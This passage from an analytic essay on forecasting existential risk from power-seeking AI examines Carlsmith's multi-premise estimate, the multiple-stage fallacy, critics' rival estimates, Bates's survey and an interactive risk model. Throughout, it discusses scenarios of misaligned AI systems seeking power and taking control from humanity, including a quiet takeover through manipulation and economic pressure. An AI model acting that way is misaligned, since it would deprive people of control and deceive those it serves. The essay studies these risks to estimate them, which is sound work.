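Some critics of chains like Carlsmith's would expect the product to be too low. Their standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast for Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or 2% overall. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online reference work, reports that Trump had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

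Arbital blames reluctance to give extreme probabilities and failure to take the earlier stages as given. It also says that even a forecaster who assumes the earlier stages may change her mind less when she imagines four victories than she would after seeing them. She may also treat an optional stage as necessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight. A motivated sceptic can also keep adding stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this way of estimating "a doomed methodology".

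The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks. Critics chose it because the unlikely event happened, and a forecaster who gives 2% to each of fifty unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. To show that multiplying stages makes estimates too low, a researcher would need many forecasts built this way, including those about candidates who lost as predicted. Wright and colleagues tried something similar with short compound events and found that the multiplied probabilities were no worse than direct forecasts. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that the method systematically gives answers that are too low. Its writer was 75% confident that the post was largely correct.

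Carlsmith, who raised the problem himself, answers that a possible bias in one method doesn't show another method is better, and that some events do require many things to happen.

He also tried the argument with three premises, keeping the 65% for APS systems becoming feasible. He gave 35% for aligned systems being much harder to build, and 20% for misaligned ones then causing an existential catastrophe by taking power from people. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. He got the same result when he turned each premise into its opposite, so that the argument was about avoiding disaster.

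This is a weak test, and Carlsmith doubts that it removes much bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make the two versions agree. Any future in which all six premises are true also satisfies the three, so the shorter argument can't be less probable than the longer one. Yet its premises multiply to 4.6%, and the longer argument's to 5.1%. The difference is only rounding, since 25% instead of 20% for the last of the three premises would have given 5.7%. A better test would give the two versions to different groups that hadn't seen each other's lists.

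Nate Soares, who thinks the report's estimate is much too low, also gave three probabilities, and his steps are close to the ones in Carlsmith's shorter argument:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |

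Both chains have three steps, but their products differ by a factor of 17, so the number of steps can't explain this disagreement. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5%. He thinks society is likely to respond so badly that it could fail even if alignment is not especially hard. He also expects few useful warnings, because he thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which a system could do enormous damage and people could still stop it. He worries about the multiple-stage fallacy too, but arguing about warnings would be more likely to change his mind than arguing about how many premises to use.

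Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, used Carlsmith's six premises with higher numbers: 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%. Their product is 30%. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%, since some could happen without all six premises being true.

Lifland objected to how the premises frame the problem. He compared the future of AI to a strategy board game, in which good players think about the positions they need to reach to win. To be safe, the world has to reach a position where none of the many people able to build a dangerous system will release one. Lifland argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular system would take over, so they forget how many people could release a dangerous one. A very high probability might be right for some premises but would feel overconfident to these readers.

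Carlsmith replied that judging whether the future goes well would bring in too many other factors, such as people misusing aligned systems or disasters unrelated to AI. He accepted that his report could have said more about the need for a lasting state in which nobody releases a dangerous system. His reply does not answer Lifland's main objection, because a forecaster can consider the same kind of catastrophe and still ask how the world would become permanently safe from it. Asking the same people both questions would show how much the framing changes their answers.

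### Spreading the uncertainty

Some forecasters think a single number for each premise hides how little anyone knows. Bates tried to deal with this in the simulation, which drew each step's answer from a different respondent. Bates borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations. Scientists often estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several very uncertain quantities, and the paper used a range for each quantity instead of a single number.

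The ranges matter in their problem. Suppose astronomers expect ten other civilisations in the galaxy. If they are sure of the number, humanity is not alone. If they instead think there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of a hundred, they still expect ten on average, but humanity is probably alone.

For a single catastrophe, however, the fair betting odds depend only on the average probability. The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, which built a later model, used this comparison to explain why adding uncertainty to Carlsmith's premises makes the risk look smaller without giving a reason to worry less.

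They also showed that the effect reverses if the premises describe what people need to survive, so that spreading out the estimates raises the typical risk instead of lowering it. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and a forecaster thinks each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. The four combinations have products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as for two steps with a 50% chance each, but the middle value is only 9%. If survival requires the two steps instead, the middle value is 9% for survival and therefore 91% for catastrophe. The average chance of catastrophe is 75%, again the same as for two steps with a 50% chance each.

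Bates's survey is more useful for comparing direct estimates of the overall risk with the product of the estimates for each premise. Among the 14 of 42 respondents who described themselves as at least partly expert, multiplying the average answers for each premise gives 29.6%, while the average direct answer was 39.1%. The direct answer was also higher than the product for the full group and for the superforecasters, as critics of long chains of premises would expect. But people who give a high probability to one premise tend to give high probabilities to the others, so the gap could appear even if each respondent's direct answer equaled the product of their own estimates.

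The experts gave a 76% chance that a system able to do great damage would take power from humanity, while the other 28 respondents gave about 48%. Bates called this the only major difference between the groups, and it is also the premise on which the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith. These gaps suggest that many people who disagree about the overall estimate are disagreeing about whether humans could regain control. Bates wanted funders to study that question instead of refining the estimate. The experts had probably chosen the field because they were already worried, so their higher number isn't good evidence that the risk is higher.

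Bates's list of steps also includes one that Carlsmith's doesn't: the chance that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic, which respondents put at 62.5%. The survey was about AI that escapes control, so Bates excluded disasters that somebody ordered. Multiplying by 62.5% therefore lowers the product by more than a third for a reason unrelated to safety.

### The interactive model

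The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive web program. Users set a probability for each premise and see the chance of reaching each stage. They can also load the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, which vary widely. The project's builders put the reviewers' median probability that all the premises hold at 9.15%. They note that two AI experts may give the same event probabilities of 15% and 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two meteorologists forecasting rain.

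The program can also replace the probability of each premise with a spread of values that matches the reviewers' disagreement. Half of the resulting estimates for the whole chain are below 1%, which the builders took to mean that an expert has a 50% chance of putting the risk below 1%. That can't describe the reviewers well if their median is 9.15%. The mismatch probably arises because the program, like Bates's simulation, draws a value for each premise independently. The builders acknowledged that it ignores correlations between the premises.

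The model also lets users include evidence that doesn't fit into a chain. They estimate the risk from broader comparisons, such as what happened to other species when humans became more intelligent than them, or how past predictions of disaster turned out. They then choose how to weight this estimate against the one from the chain. If a user gets 5% from the chain and 20% from the comparisons, a plain weighted average is about 9% when the chain counts three times as much, and 12.5% when the two count equally. People at a workshop on the model favoured equal weights over its default setting. No record of outcomes shows which weights to use.

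The builders hoped that an explicit model would help people who disagree about AI talk to each other. Their precedent was a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. After a similar model turned the discussion towards specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on one plan, and the state made it law. Like the choice of ammunition in Denver, this is evidence that people will accept a decision reached this way, but not that the model's numbers were accurate.

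The workshop also showed how much the argument depends on what its premises mean. Participants thought the trillion-dollar threshold didn't fit some takeovers they could imagine, such as a quiet one in which AI systems gain power through manipulation and economic pressure. They took the alignment premise to mean that at least one misaligned system would exist somewhere, which leaves room for well-behaved systems that could help defend against it. A forecaster judging the later premises then has to average over futures with good defences, no defences, or too little time to respond. Some participants wanted to split the alignment premise in two.

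Other writers divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to its own list, which has separate claims about misalignment and power-seeking. The list also includes the claim that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. A forecaster who used this list would judge different steps and might not reach the same overall estimate.

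### What events could test

Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because many of his readers should live to see whether he was right. Some of the evidence about the first premise has already arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 questions that have since been settled, three of them about how well AI systems would score on standard tests. The forecasters had given these probabilities to the results that occurred:

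| Test | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Three test scores are a small sample, and the people in this tournament weren't necessarily the ones who reviewed Carlsmith's report. Still, the result is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how quickly AI will improve.

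Evidence that APS systems are feasible does little to settle the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters who judged his premises. The superforecasters already gave such systems an 80% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. If that premise became certain and nothing else changed, their product would rise from 0.21% to 0.26% and his from 5.1% to 7.9%, so his would still be about thirty times theirs. If the premises about incentives and the difficulty of alignment also became certain, the products would be 0.5% and 25%. Confirming each premise would widen the gap slightly, because Carlsmith was less sure of these premises than the superforecasters were.

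Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned AI does more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. These estimates are so close that even if the damage happened, it would be almost no evidence for Carlsmith over the superforecasters or the reverse, and might not settle their disagreement. They disagree more about whether humanity would then lose power for good, which Carlsmith thinks has a 40% chance and the superforecasters think has a 5% chance.
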